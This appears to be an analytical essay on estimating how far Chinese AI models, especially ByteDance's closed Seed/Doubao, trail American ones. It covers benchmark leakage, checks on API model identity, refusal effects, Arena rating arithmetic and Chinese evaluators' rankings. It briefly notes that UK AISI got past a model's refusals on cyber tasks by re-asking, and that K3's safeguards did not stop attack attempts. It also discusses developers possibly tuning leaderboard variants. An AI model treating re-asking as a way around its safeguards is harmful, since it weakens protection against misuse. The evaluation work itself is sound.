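Several evaluators avoid this by using open-weight models hosted by other companies. Epoch AI's main private benchmark, FrontierMath, has 338 mathematics problems, of which Epoch has published only twelve. Epoch says the hardest can take a specialist several days. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on Fireworks, an American hosting company, "for data security". Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning problems, takes the same precaution. Ihle and colleagues (2026) say in *How far behind are open models*,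 a study of 17 benchmarks, that METR does too. AISI also avoided the developers' own services when it tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro.

This solution doesn't carry over to a closed model such as Seed 2.0 Pro, which only companies that ByteDance chooses can host. DeepInfra offers the model, but that helps only if DeepInfra runs it on its own machines. If DeepInfra forwards the questions to ByteDance, ByteDance receives them just as it would through BytePlus.

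The ARC Prize Foundation runs its semi-private puzzles on closed models, but it requires more than a developer's agreement to keep no data. It tests models from "trusted sources" and requires a commercial API to earn its owner more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many paying customers has less reason to tune its model to one benchmark. The policy names OpenAI, xAI and Google as examples. ByteDance may well earn enough, but the foundation has discretion over whom to trust. It rarely verifies outside entries that send its puzzles to an API it doesn't trust.

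ARC Prize also looks for signs that its puzzles have leaked by comparing scores on its public puzzles, which anyone can train on, with scores on the semi-private ones. If the difference shrinks over time, the semi-private puzzles may have ended up in training data. It also replaces the whole benchmark about once a year, so a leaked set stops being useful fairly quickly.

Artificial Analysis seems less worried. It ran K3 on AA-Briefcase, its private test of long office projects, before the weights were released. K3 came second to Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder. Artificial Analysis presumably had to send the tasks to servers Moonshot controlled. It may have had an agreement with Moonshot, but if the tasks leaked, later Kimi models could have an unfair advantage on the test.

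### Leaks to American developers

American developers have seen more of some private benchmarks than Chinese developers have. OpenAI paid for the first 300 FrontierMath questions and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI can see the questions and solutions except a set of 50 that Epoch holds back. In Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems Epoch used to test models in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. ARC Prize has sent its semi-private puzzles to the American companies whose closed models it tests.

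If this access has raised American models' scores, it has made China's lag look longer, because American models reached each score earlier than they would have without it. Nobody has shown that it raised scores, but the possibility complicates the most interesting result from private benchmarks.

Ihle and colleagues divided each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points. For each step, they counted the months between when the first closed model reached it and when the first open-weight model did. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The results were almost the same for Chinese open-weight models alone.

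The authors think this is at least partly because developers of open-weight models train towards public tests or fail to filter them out of their training data. They also suspect that precautions against leaks make the gap on private tests look longer. Evaluators with private questions rely more than others on companies that host someone else's model, and these companies sometimes run it slightly badly because of bugs or different software. American developers' access to FrontierMath and ARC-AGI could bias the result in the same direction, so contamination probably accounts for less than the full four months.

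For Seed, the choice of benchmarks could therefore shift the apparent lag by several months. Suppose evaluators test Seed 2.0 Pro only on public benchmarks, to protect their private ones, and find it five months behind. One would expect the same lag from an ordinary open-weight model on public tests. But evaluators might conclude that ByteDance is well ahead of the open-weight developers if they compared this result with those developers' lag of eight to ten months on private tests.

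### Testing by hand and using questions once

An evaluator without API access can still test a model through its app. Epoch AI did this in 2025 with several models that had no API yet, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. Its staff pasted the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems into the web apps and marked the answers themselves. GPT-5 Pro solved six. Once an API was available, Epoch ran the model again on its usual setup. GPT-5 Pro solved six again, and Epoch reports that it solved eight different problems across the two runs.

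So testing by hand can give about the same score as testing through an API, at least on a short benchmark. The changes in which problems GPT-5 Pro solved are also a reason to be cautious about small tests. With so few successes, luck on two or three problems changes the score by a third or more.

Evaluators could test Doubao in the same way, but ByteDance would receive the questions without any agreement about what it may keep. Instead, they could write new questions, put them to Seed and a few reference models in the same week, and then publish them. ByteDance couldn't have trained on the questions beforehand, and it would no longer matter if it kept them. New competition problems work in much the same way if evaluators use them soon after the competition. However, good questions are expensive to produce, and a test used only once can't show progress from one year to the next. It could still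 show where Seed stands relative to Kimi or GLM, which is most of the missing information.

### Which model is answering?

An API returns an answer and the name of a model, and the tester usually has to trust that the name is correct. The developer may have updated the model without changing the name. A reseller may save money by answering with a cheaper model, or with a compressed copy of the right one. Even an honest host may have a bug that affects the answers.

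With an open-weight model, a tester can check whether the API is running the same model, with the same settings, as their own copy. Suppose they send the same unfinished sentence to both, a hundred times each. Their copy continues with "blue" 60 times and "grey" 40 times, while the API's split is 85 to 15. If the model and settings were the same, chance would almost never produce a difference that large. Testers can detect smaller changes by using many different sentences. Ihle and colleagues mention a cheaper but less sensitive method, which is to compare several hosts of the same model. They add that it is hard to rule out a subtle problem completely.

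No outside tester is known to have a reference copy of Seed 2.0 Pro. Testers can send the same prompts to BytePlus and to a reseller. If the answers differ, at least one of the two must be serving something other than the build ByteDance described, but both could be doing so even if the answers match. Testers can also rerun a fixed set of public questions on BytePlus every week to see whether the answers change.

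The two builds of Seed 2.0 Lite scored eight percentage points apart on BrowseComp. A tester would need about 250 questions in each run to distinguish an observed drop of that size from chance, and about 500 to be fairly confident of detecting a real one. A test like ExploitBench, with 41 tasks, would usually miss a drop that size.

Even a large gap between a developer's score and an outside evaluator's may have nothing to do with the model. Anthropic reported 65% on the science test GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs. Epoch blames differences in settings, which it says are hard to trace because companies often don't publish their prompts. Epoch has also seen models score below 25%, which is worse than random guessing, because they gave their answers in the wrong format. One of them, the Chinese open-weight model Yi-34B-Chat,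 scored 15%. So if an outside evaluator measured Seed ten points below ByteDance's claim, that alone wouldn't show that ByteDance had exaggerated.

### Filters and refusals

Benchmarks usually count a refusal as a wrong answer. If a model can solve 60% of the tasks but a filter blocks one task in ten at random, the model will score 54%, and its lag will look longer than it is.

Refusals hardly affected the British and American cyber tests of Chinese models. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly when it involved working out how a compiled program functions, and AISI got around this by asking again a few times. Refusals could matter more in tests of Seed. Without ByteDance's cooperation, the institutes would be comparing a filtered Seed with unfiltered American models, which would make Seed look further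 behind than it is.

An evaluator also has to count each model's refusals separately, rather than assume that Chinese models refuse more and correct their scores by a standard amount. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent the same requests to twelve American and twelve Chinese models. Most of the requests asked for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else. Individual models refused between about 1% and 35% of the requests. The Chinese models refused somewhat more on average, but the difference was small enough that it could have been chance.

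Results also depend on the language of the test. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. In *PowerBench*, many models refused much more in some languages than in others, though the pattern varied by model. Political filters probably have little effect on the mathematics and programming scores that dominate most estimates of the lag, because those questions rarely touch on sensitive topics. The filters could have more effect on tests of general knowledge.

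Even when a model's weights are public, a tester who rents the model from a host with its own filters may partly be testing those filters. K3's weights were public when Anzen Research audited it, but the group warns that some of its refusal and knowledge scores partly measure the provider's behaviour. Some of the audit's other results differed several-fold between two configurations of the same model.

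### What outsiders have measured on closed Chinese models

Despite these problems, a tester willing to use only public benchmarks could run them on Seed 2.0 Pro through BytePlus in a few days, but independent results are scarce. Artificial Analysis' *Doubao Seed Code* covers a closed coding model that ByteDance released on 11 November 2025. That model is three months older than Seed 2.0 Pro and specialises in programming, so it is a poor guide to what ByteDance's flagship could do in 2026.

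One person in an online discussion of Doubao reported that they had run Seed 2.0 Pro on five benchmarks and found it decent but not among the top models. This is weak evidence, because they gave no scores and it isn't clear whether "top" meant in the world or in China. Still, they had run tests, while others in the discussion were impressed by ByteDance's published results. If Seed 2.0 Pro had been far ahead of the other Chinese models, five benchmarks would probably have been enough to notice.

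The evidence about Alibaba's closed flagship, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, is better. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) published the model's scores next to those of Chinese open-weight models.

| Model | Weights | Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | GDPval-AA (office tasks, Elo rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Closed | 26% | 1170 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | 25% | 1192 |
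| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 22% | 1186 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | Open | 22% | 1074 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | not given | 1316 |

Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the closed model, was at best slightly ahead on the academic questions and trailed three of the four open-weight models on the office tasks. Elo ratings are based on comparing models in pairs, and under the usual formula, Kimi K2.5's 146-point lead means it would win about 70% of its comparisons with Qwen3-Max-Thinking. An evaluator who left out the closed model would have underestimated the best performance among these models only slightly, if at all, on these two tests.

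The closed Qwen flagship was about as good as the models other companies were giving away, which is some evidence against the idea that Chinese companies publish their weaker models and keep the strong ones for themselves. But the result doesn't show what other companies' closed models can do, and ByteDance has far more users to learn from than most of these developers.

### Keeping both the weights and the questions secret

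ARC Prize's agreements work only if the provider keeps its promise. A secure enclave would replace part of that promise with a technical check. An enclave is a protected area of a chip whose contents stay encrypted, so even the machine's owner can't read them. When a program starts inside it, the chip produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of exactly which program is running.

To test Seed in an enclave, ByteDance and the evaluator would first agree on a program that runs the benchmark, and each would inspect its code. They would start the program in the enclave and check the chip's statement to confirm that the code was unchanged. ByteDance would then send the encrypted weights, and the evaluator would send the encrypted questions, along with keys that only this program could use. The program would put the questions to the model and send the answers to the evaluator. ByteDance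 would see only the final score, and the evaluator would never see the weights.

This would remove several obstacles. The evaluator could use private questions without having to trust ByteDance to delete them. The program could record a digital fingerprint of the weights, so that both sides could confirm next year that they were testing the same build. The model would not be secretly updated during the test, and it would have no extra filter unless both sides had agreed to include one.

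ByteDance could still supply a different model from the one it sells, such as a version with extra training for the test, or a weaker one if it wanted to seem less advanced. To check, the evaluator could send the same public prompts to the enclave and to BytePlus and compare the answers statistically, as testers can already do with open-weight models. If the two sets of answers differed, the score would be weak evidence of the product's capabilities.

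Both sides would also have to trust the chip's maker and whoever hosts the machine, since someone with physical access has more ways to attack it. ByteDance would probably not accept a US government data centre, and CAISI would probably not accept one of ByteDance's, so they would need a host that both trust. Long hacking tests would be harder to arrange than question-and-answer benchmarks, because the simulated network would also have to run inside the protected area, or ByteDance might be able to watch the traffic. This is a lot of work for a company that hasn't decided whether it wants outsiders to measure its best model. Selling API access to foreign evaluators on launch day and keeping each build available for a year would be much easier, and would be enough to run most public benchmarks.

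## Public leaderboards and user votes

ByteDance has also supplied previews of Seed to Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers from anonymous models. Voters don't need a ByteDance account, and they write their own questions, so there is no secret test set to leak. Votes on one of these previews led to Stanford University's widely quoted finding in spring 2026 that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one.

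### How votes become ratings

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method closely related to Elo. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the share of votes that A should win against B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the votes. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64%, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%.

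Arena's software calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes. Two models don't need many direct matchups, because votes against shared opponents also count. Suppose model A wins 70% of its votes against model C, and model B wins 60% against C. A's odds against C are 7 to 3 and B's are 3 to 2. Dividing A's odds by B's gives 14 to 9, so A should win about 61% of the votes against B.

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to get a public rating. Visitors see new and leading models more often than others, and the software reweights the votes to make up for this. The company published that software in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* and releases some of the votes, so outsiders can check the arithmetic, but not which model a developer connected to the site.

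### Stanford's 2.7%

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares the top American and Chinese models on Arena as of March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The lead was 39 points (2.7% of 1,464), and Stanford concluded that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". This claim about China's progress therefore rests on a closed model.

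The figure spread quickly, under headlines such as Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) and, in Fortune, Rogelberg's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (2026). The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7%, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. That comparison mixes a percentage of an Arena rating with a difference in the share of questions that models answer correctly.

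A 39-point lead means that Claude should win about 56% of the votes against ByteDance's preview. The 2.7% figure isn't useful, because an Arena rating has no natural zero and the formula for predicting votes uses only the difference between two ratings. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model, the predicted votes would stay the same, but Claude would have 503 points, the preview would have 464, and the American lead would be 8.4%.

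The zero point varies in practice. *Arena-Rank* rates an improved version of DeepSeek's R1 at 1,074 in its worked example, while Stanford rates the original R1 at 1,400.

Expressing gaps between Arena ratings as percentages also makes large gaps look small. In November 2026, the top model on Arena had 1,527 points, and Granite 4.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, had 1,305. The top model's rating was only 17% higher, but it should win 78% of the votes between them. Stanford's report gives closed models' 49-point lead over open-weight ones as both 3.4% and 3.3%, presumably because the lead was divided by a different model's rating each time.

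### How much the closed model changed the estimate

Without ByteDance's preview, the best Chinese model in Stanford's comparison would probably have been GLM-5, the top open-weight model, with 1,454 points. Claude should win about 57% of the votes against GLM-5 and 56% against the preview, so leaving out every closed Chinese model would have barely changed the estimated gap between Claude and the best Chinese model.

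The same is true of the lag in months. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists the date each model joined the site. In Stanford's chart of the top 15, the oldest American model above ByteDance's preview was Grok 4.1 Thinking. Arena added Grok 4.1 Thinking on 17 November 2025 and the preview on 15 February 2026, so ByteDance was about three months behind. GLM-5 joined on 11 February. In a copy of the leaderboard from 8 April, in MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026), the oldest American models above GLM-5 were the two versions of Grok 4.1, both added on 17 November, so GLM-5 was also about three months behind.

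ByteDance held the top Chinese place only briefly. In January, Baidu's closed Ernie 5.0 was the only Chinese model in Arena's top ten, in eighth place. By 8 April, a few days before the press reported Stanford's figure, the highest-ranked Chinese model was Z.ai's GLM-5.1, in 14th place. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.5 Max Preview was 15th, and Dola Seed 2.0 Pro, the finished version of ByteDance's model, was 18th.

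In a later copy of the ratings, from around June, open and closed Chinese models were mixed together. lmlearning.cn's *Text Generation Arena 文本生成模型排行榜* lists the closed Qwen 3.5 Max Preview at 1,466, Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 1,465, GLM-5 at 1,457 and Dola Seed 2.0 Pro at 1,456. The margins of error are four to six points, so none of these models is clearly ahead of the next. At least among the models that developers have put on Arena, closed models don't have noticeably higher ratings than open ones.

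### The gap in November 2026

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Arena (2026) leaderboard on 22 November 2026 with 1,527 points. No Chinese model was in the top 15, and the 15th model had 1,493 points. Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 1,481, so the best Chinese model was between 34 and 46 points behind the leader, which should win 55–57% of the votes against it. By this measure, the gap was about the same as in March.

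The gap looks much larger, however, when measured in months. Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena added on 6 February, still had 1,503 points in November, more than any Chinese model. MiMo-V2.6-Pro joined Arena in September, so it was at least seven months behind in user votes. That lag is much closer to CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro than to "near-parity".

Both descriptions can be right because ratings at the top of Arena rise slowly. The leading score rose 24 points between March and November, or about three points a month. On CAISI's scale, where a point means the same change in odds, the American frontier was rising by nearly 60 points a month. At three points a month, an error of a few points in a rating can shift the lag by a month or two, so I wouldn't put much weight on lags in months estimated from votes alone.

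### Why votes and hard tasks can disagree

Arena describes its text leaderboard as a ranking for "everyday chat". Most leading models can write a polite email or suggest a recipe, so votes on such requests are nearly random and narrow the gaps between the models' ratings. In November 2025, Arena classified about a third of its prompts as hard and only 5.5% as expert-level.

If a model wins two-thirds of the votes on the third of prompts that are hard and half the votes on the rest, it wins 56% overall. That gives it a 39-point lead, the same as Claude's lead over ByteDance's preview. On the hard prompts alone, it would lead by 120 points. A model that won every vote on expert prompts and half the votes on the rest would lead by only 19 points overall.

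CAISI and Arena have both rated Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI scored them 999 and 800, which means that when only one of the two solves a task, it should be Claude about 76% of the time. Arena rated them 1,503 and 1,458 in November, which means that Claude should win only 56% of the votes between them.

Voters may also prefer the worse answer. Stanford HAI warns that preferences may not match correctness, and that voters can favour an answer for its length, style or position on the screen. Voters who don't already know the answer to their question will often struggle to tell which model got it right. In MUFG's list, the chat version of GPT-5.2 ranked 8th. GPT-5.2 High, which reasons at length before it answers, ranked 40th, two places below the much older GPT-4o, although few people would choose GPT-4o over it for a difficult mathematics problem.

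Arena tries to correct for style. Its software can add features such as answer length to the Bradley-Terry formula and estimate how each one affects votes, so that a model gets less credit for simply writing more. Stanford used ratings with this correction. In May 2026, Arena also began correcting some votes for two other biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. These corrections work only for things that Arena measures, and a confident or flattering tone is harder to measure than length.

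### What a preview says about the finished model

ByteDance wrote in *Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview Model Release on Arena* (2026) that it was still experimenting with the model that appears in Stanford's comparison and had not yet finalised it.

Whether ByteDance ever sold the preview matters little for estimates of the Chinese frontier. If the preview earned 1,464 points, the company had a model that good at winning votes in February 2026. But the difference matters a lot for claims about what users get, because the developer may have tuned the preview to please voters.

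Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known warning that a leaderboard rank may not apply to the released version of a model. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was second on Arena in April 2025, according to MUFG. In November 2026, the version that Meta released ranked 260th. Newer models have pushed down everything from that period, but Grok 3 Preview, fourth in April 2025, had fallen only to 158th by November 2026. Stanford reports that critics accused Meta of tuning special variants for the leaderboard, which Meta disputed.

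ByteDance's preview seems to have been a much better guide to the finished model. Dola Seed 2.0 Pro had 1,456 points around June, only eight fewer than the preview had in March. A general fall in ratings doesn't explain the difference, because GLM-5's rating rose by three points over the same period. But eight points would change the expected share of votes by only about one percentage point. Arena added the finished model on 6 April, nine days after the date on the build that ByteDance sells abroad, so people probably voted on that build. The rating doesn't show whether Doubao's users in China get the same model.

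Arena's rules for previews are now fairly strict. Under its April 2026 policy, a developer that wants a public score for a preview must confirm in writing that the preview is identical to the model it will release, and must release that model within two weeks of the score. Arena removes the preview if it finds a difference. A December 2025 copy of the policy from LMArena doesn't include this procedure, so the rules may have been looser when ByteDance submitted its preview in February. Arena still has to rely mostly on the developer's word because it doesn't have the weights.

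### Private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argues that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies, which could test many variants of a model in private and publish only the best score. It also says that Arena gave developers of closed models more data than developers of open ones, and that it retired many models without telling their developers.

Testing many variants inflates the best score even if all the variants are equally good, because one will get a lucky run of votes. The size of the effect is disputed. Arena replied that the paper's figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes come in. Arena also said that any developer may test several variants, and it now marks scores from private testing as preliminary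 until enough people have voted on the released model.

ByteDance may have tested two variants before its February preview. Aigazine, a weak source, attributed the anonymous Arena models "Pisces-llm-0206a" and "Pisces-llm-0206b" to the company. With 3,000 votes each, a rating has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, and picking the higher-rated of two equally good variants would add about four points on average by chance. That could explain a good part of the preview's 10-point lead over GLM-5, but not how ByteDance came within 39 points of Claude.

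It is harder to rule out that developers adapt their models to Arena's voters. Arena gives developers some of the conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models. Singh and colleagues reported that training on Arena data improved a model's results by 112%, but Arena objected that they had measured this on a separate 500-question test with an AI judge and no human votes. Arena also argues that a large rise in a model's rating has to come from real improvement, but a company can make a model better at pleasing Arena's visitors without making it better at the tasks that CAISI or UK AISI would test.

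### Seed 2.1 on Code Arena

ByteDance used Arena again for its next model. In *Seed-2.1-Preview Model Release on Arena* (2026), ByteDance announced early access to Seed 2.1 Pro Preview on 19 June 2026 and promised to add the model to two of its products, Feishu Spark and Coze, within two weeks. Arena added the preview to Code Arena on 21 June. Neither ByteDance's announcement nor Arena's changelog gives the preview's rank or score.

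Code Arena is a separate leaderboard that ranks models on building websites and web apps. Its ratings come from different votes, so they can't be compared directly with the 1,464 points that ByteDance's earlier preview earned for chat. Even a very high rank would mainly show that voters liked the web pages Seed produced.

Arena's changelog, which runs to 26 October, lists neither the finished Seed 2.1 Pro nor any later ByteDance language model. ByteDance was still on the site, since Arena added its image model Seedream 5.0 Pro in July and its video model Seedance 2.5 in August. The company may have seen disappointing results in private, or it may have had other priorities. Either way, a voting site can make up for limited access only while the developer wants to take part.

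### Bloomberg's 6%

According to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, Bloomberg Intelligence (Bloomberg's research arm) reported in July 2026 that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous 12 months.

The article attributes the 6% figure to "top AI benchmarks" without saying which ones. The only ranking it names is LiveBench, where Chinese models had taken two places. LiveBench marks answers as right or wrong instead of asking people to vote. If the 6% comes from scores of that kind, it is more meaningful than Stanford's 2.7%, because a score of zero means a model got nothing right. An American model scoring 80% and a Chinese model scoring 75% would be about 6% apart.

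Bloomberg's own measure of the gap was falling, and it averaged at least 10% over a period that included Stanford's March comparison, so the difference between the two figures doesn't mean that the gap doubled between March and June. The figures also depend on different models. The Next Web credits the narrowing to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi, both open-weight, so Bloomberg's estimate doesn't seem to require a closed Chinese model.

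## Tests by evaluators in China and Hong Kong

Evaluators in China can buy the models that ByteDance sells only to Chinese customers. In November 2026, the Chinese evaluation project SuperCLUE published a ranking that included Seed 2.1 Pro, the flagship that was missing from BytePlus in early August. It scored 42 points, compared with 61 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-ranked open-weight model, and 74 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01 (*最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲*, 2026).

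At least one team has tested ByteDance's flagship model and found it well behind Chinese models that foreigners can also test. How much people outside China can rely on such results depends on the test questions and on how the evaluators got access to the American models.

### The study that ranked Doubao first

A year earlier, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 Chinese and 13 American models in Chinese for *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese-language Contexts*. They work mainly at the University of Hong Kong's business school, which has its own AI evaluation lab. Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking), a version that reasons at length before it answers, came first with 93 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 with 91.5 and its older o3 with 91.

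Half of the score came from basic logic and half from what the team calls contextual reasoning, which covers common sense, academic subjects, decisions under uncertainty and ethics. The team wrote or heavily adapted 90% of the questions, so contamination is less of a worry than with most public tests. The rest came from China's university entrance exam and international benchmarks. Thirty-eight postgraduate researchers from leading Chinese universities marked the answers for accuracy, logic and conciseness.

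Most of Doubao's 1.5-point lead over GPT-5 came from common sense, where Doubao scored 97 and GPT-5 scored 88. Common sense seems to count for an eighth of the total, so that difference is worth about 1.1 points. One sample question describes a relative in six steps, starting from your mother's sister, and asks what you should call her. The steps lead back to your mother's sister. In English you could call her "aunt", but Chinese has a separate word for a mother's sister, so the question partly tests knowledge of Chinese.

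Another quarter of the total depends on the graders' opinions about ethics and difficult decisions. One question is whether a new employee should help a manager hide financial problems. Without these two categories, o3 would have tied with Doubao at about 95 points, and GPT-5 would have had 93.5.

The lead could also be luck. Jiang and colleagues give neither the number of questions nor a margin of error. If each answer were scored as right or wrong, they would have needed roughly 2,400 questions to distinguish a 1.5-point lead from chance.

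The biggest problem is probably that the team tested GPT-5 only in automatic mode, in which OpenAI's software chooses whether the model reasons at length, while Doubao had its reasoning switched on throughout. The team noticed that GPT-5 didn't reason at length on some of the harder questions, and that this led to errors.

### The same lab with harder questions

In October 2025, HKU Business School (2025) published the lab's results on two harder sets of questions, also in Chinese. One set combined text with images, and the other had problems like those in the International Mathematical Olympiad. This time the lab tested GPT-5 in both modes.

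| Model | General reasoning | Reasoning about images | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | not tested | 91 | 48 |
| GPT-5 (Auto) | 91.5 | 85 | 22 |
| GPT-o3 | 91 | 87 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.5 | 75 | 44 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) | 93 | 85 | 20 |
| Qwen 3 (Thinking) | 89.5 | 78 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5 | text only | 20 |

Doubao fell from first place to joint 17th on the Olympiad problems. GPT-5 scored more than twice as high with reasoning on as in automatic mode, so it might well have come first in the earlier study too if the lab had tested it that way.

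The general reasoning questions were too easy to separate the best models, eleven of which scored between 88 and 93. On the Olympiad problems, GPT-5 scored 28 points higher than Doubao. CAISI's results showed that DeepSeek's choice of mathematics competitions had also hidden differences between its own models and American ones.

Qwen 3, from a family that Alibaba mostly publishes for download, beat Doubao on the Olympiad problems, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 tied with Doubao. An evaluator who left Doubao out would therefore not have underestimated the best Chinese model on the hardest questions. On images, though, Doubao was the only Chinese model in the top five, and leaving it out would have lowered the best Chinese score by a few points.

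In its summary of the first study, HKU sensibly limits its praise for Chinese models to "Chinese inputs". But language can't fully explain why Doubao came first, because American models took the top six places on the Olympiad problems, which were also in Chinese.

### Pictures, and what the lab means by safety

The lab's 2026 update, *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告（2026）*, covers only images. 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models released before January 2026 on more than 300 questions. They wrote the questions by hand, with help from art experts, and designed them to be unanswerable without the picture. Some are about what is wrong with a colour palette or how a painting's composition works. Gemini 3 Pro came first, and ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Vision was in the leading group.

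The two image tests ranked the American models differently. In October 2025, OpenAI's models took four of the top five places and Gemini 2.5 Pro was far down the list. A few months later, Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the top and the GPT models were in the middle of the international field. Scores on the later test depend on taste as well as reasoning, which may explain some of the difference. But ByteDance did well on both tests, so its strength with images looks more solid than its first place in general reasoning. That strength also fits the company's emphasis on image and video understanding.

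蒋 and colleagues also scored safety, and Doubao Seed 1.6 led with 6.29, just ahead of Baidu's Ernie 4.5. They describe some leading foreign models as poorly adapted to Chinese conditions. The questions cover topics including discrimination, privacy, copyright and illegal activity. One includes a photograph of an opium poppy and asks how to grow it. The reference answer identifies the plant and warns that growing it privately is illegal in mainland China. A model could therefore lose marks for legal advice that would be good in another country.

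This score measures whether Seed responds appropriately to awkward questions. It does not measure dangerous capability, which is how much a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. A model could refuse every such request and still have the knowledge, and someone might find a way around the refusals. The hacking tests that UK AISI and CAISI ran on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 come much closer to measuring dangerous capability, but they did not include Seed.

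Chinese groups are better placed to test Seed for these dangers. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, both study severe risks from advanced models. Either could use Seed through Volcano Engine without asking ByteDance for special access, but for the most sensitive tests they would still want ByteDance to switch off its filters.

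### SuperCLUE's two rounds

SuperCLUE grew out of CLUE, a test of Chinese language understanding that dozens of researchers set up, according to the South China Morning Post. Tencent's and Alibaba's models eventually scored higher than people on CLUE, so researchers could no longer use it to tell the best models apart.

A 2026 SuperCLUE round, held after DeepSeek released V4 Pro, tested 21 models on 492 questions covering mathematics, science, programming, planning, following precise instructions and avoiding made-up facts. Foreign models took the top four places: a Gemini model, GPT-5.5, a Claude Opus model and a model from Google's cheaper Flash line. HK01's *最新AI評測出爐* reports that three Chinese models were close together around fifth place. They were the open-weight V4 Pro and two closed models, Qwen3.7-Max and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro.

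Foreign evaluators have mostly lacked this kind of comparison. The same team gave the same questions to ByteDance's closed flagship and to an open-weight model that CAISI had measured in detail, and found the two models about equally good. Their Arena ratings, taken some months apart, differ by only two points.

By November, ByteDance had fallen behind on SuperCLUE's test.

| Model | Weights | SuperCLUE score, November 2026 |
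|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 73.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | 71.76 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 61.46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 58.95 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 50.66 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | Closed | 42.06 |

Seed shared sixth place among the Chinese models. SuperCLUE tested a build labelled 260915, apparently from 15 September, so it wasn't an outdated version from the June launch. The result fits the August reports that the Seed team was trying to catch up in coding.

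The tasks had also changed. The November round combined mathematics and science into one task, replaced the programming and planning tasks with programming work in which the model acts on its own over many steps, and added very long documents. Seed may have fallen partly because the new test suited it less, so the two rounds don't reliably measure how fast it slipped.

At least one result in the November ranking is strange. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 34.57, below the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash at 36.40 and 27 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Arena, MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 1,481 points that month, and IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,483. Arena's votes on everyday chat can miss large differences in ability, which may be why the two models are so close there, but it is harder to explain why Xiaomi's stronger model would score below its cheaper one. SuperCLUE may have run MiMo badly,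 and if so, it could have done the same with Seed.

SuperCLUE treats models within one point of each other as tied, which seems too narrow. With 492 questions marked right or wrong, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four points either way. HK01 doesn't give the number of questions in the November round, but if it was similar, chance would be unlikely to explain Seed's deficit of more than eight points against GLM-5.3, and even less likely to explain the 19-point gap to Kimi.

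### Do Chinese evaluators favour Chinese models?

SuperCLUE's results don't look like propaganda. Foreign models led both rounds, and Kimi was 12 points behind Gemini in November.

An American-led comparison from the same autumn shows a similar gap between the top models. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October, giving 60% of the weight to private questions or questions with hidden answers. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. On the new index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, which is 79% of Claude Opus 5.5's leading score of 58, compared with 83% of Gemini's score on SuperCLUE.

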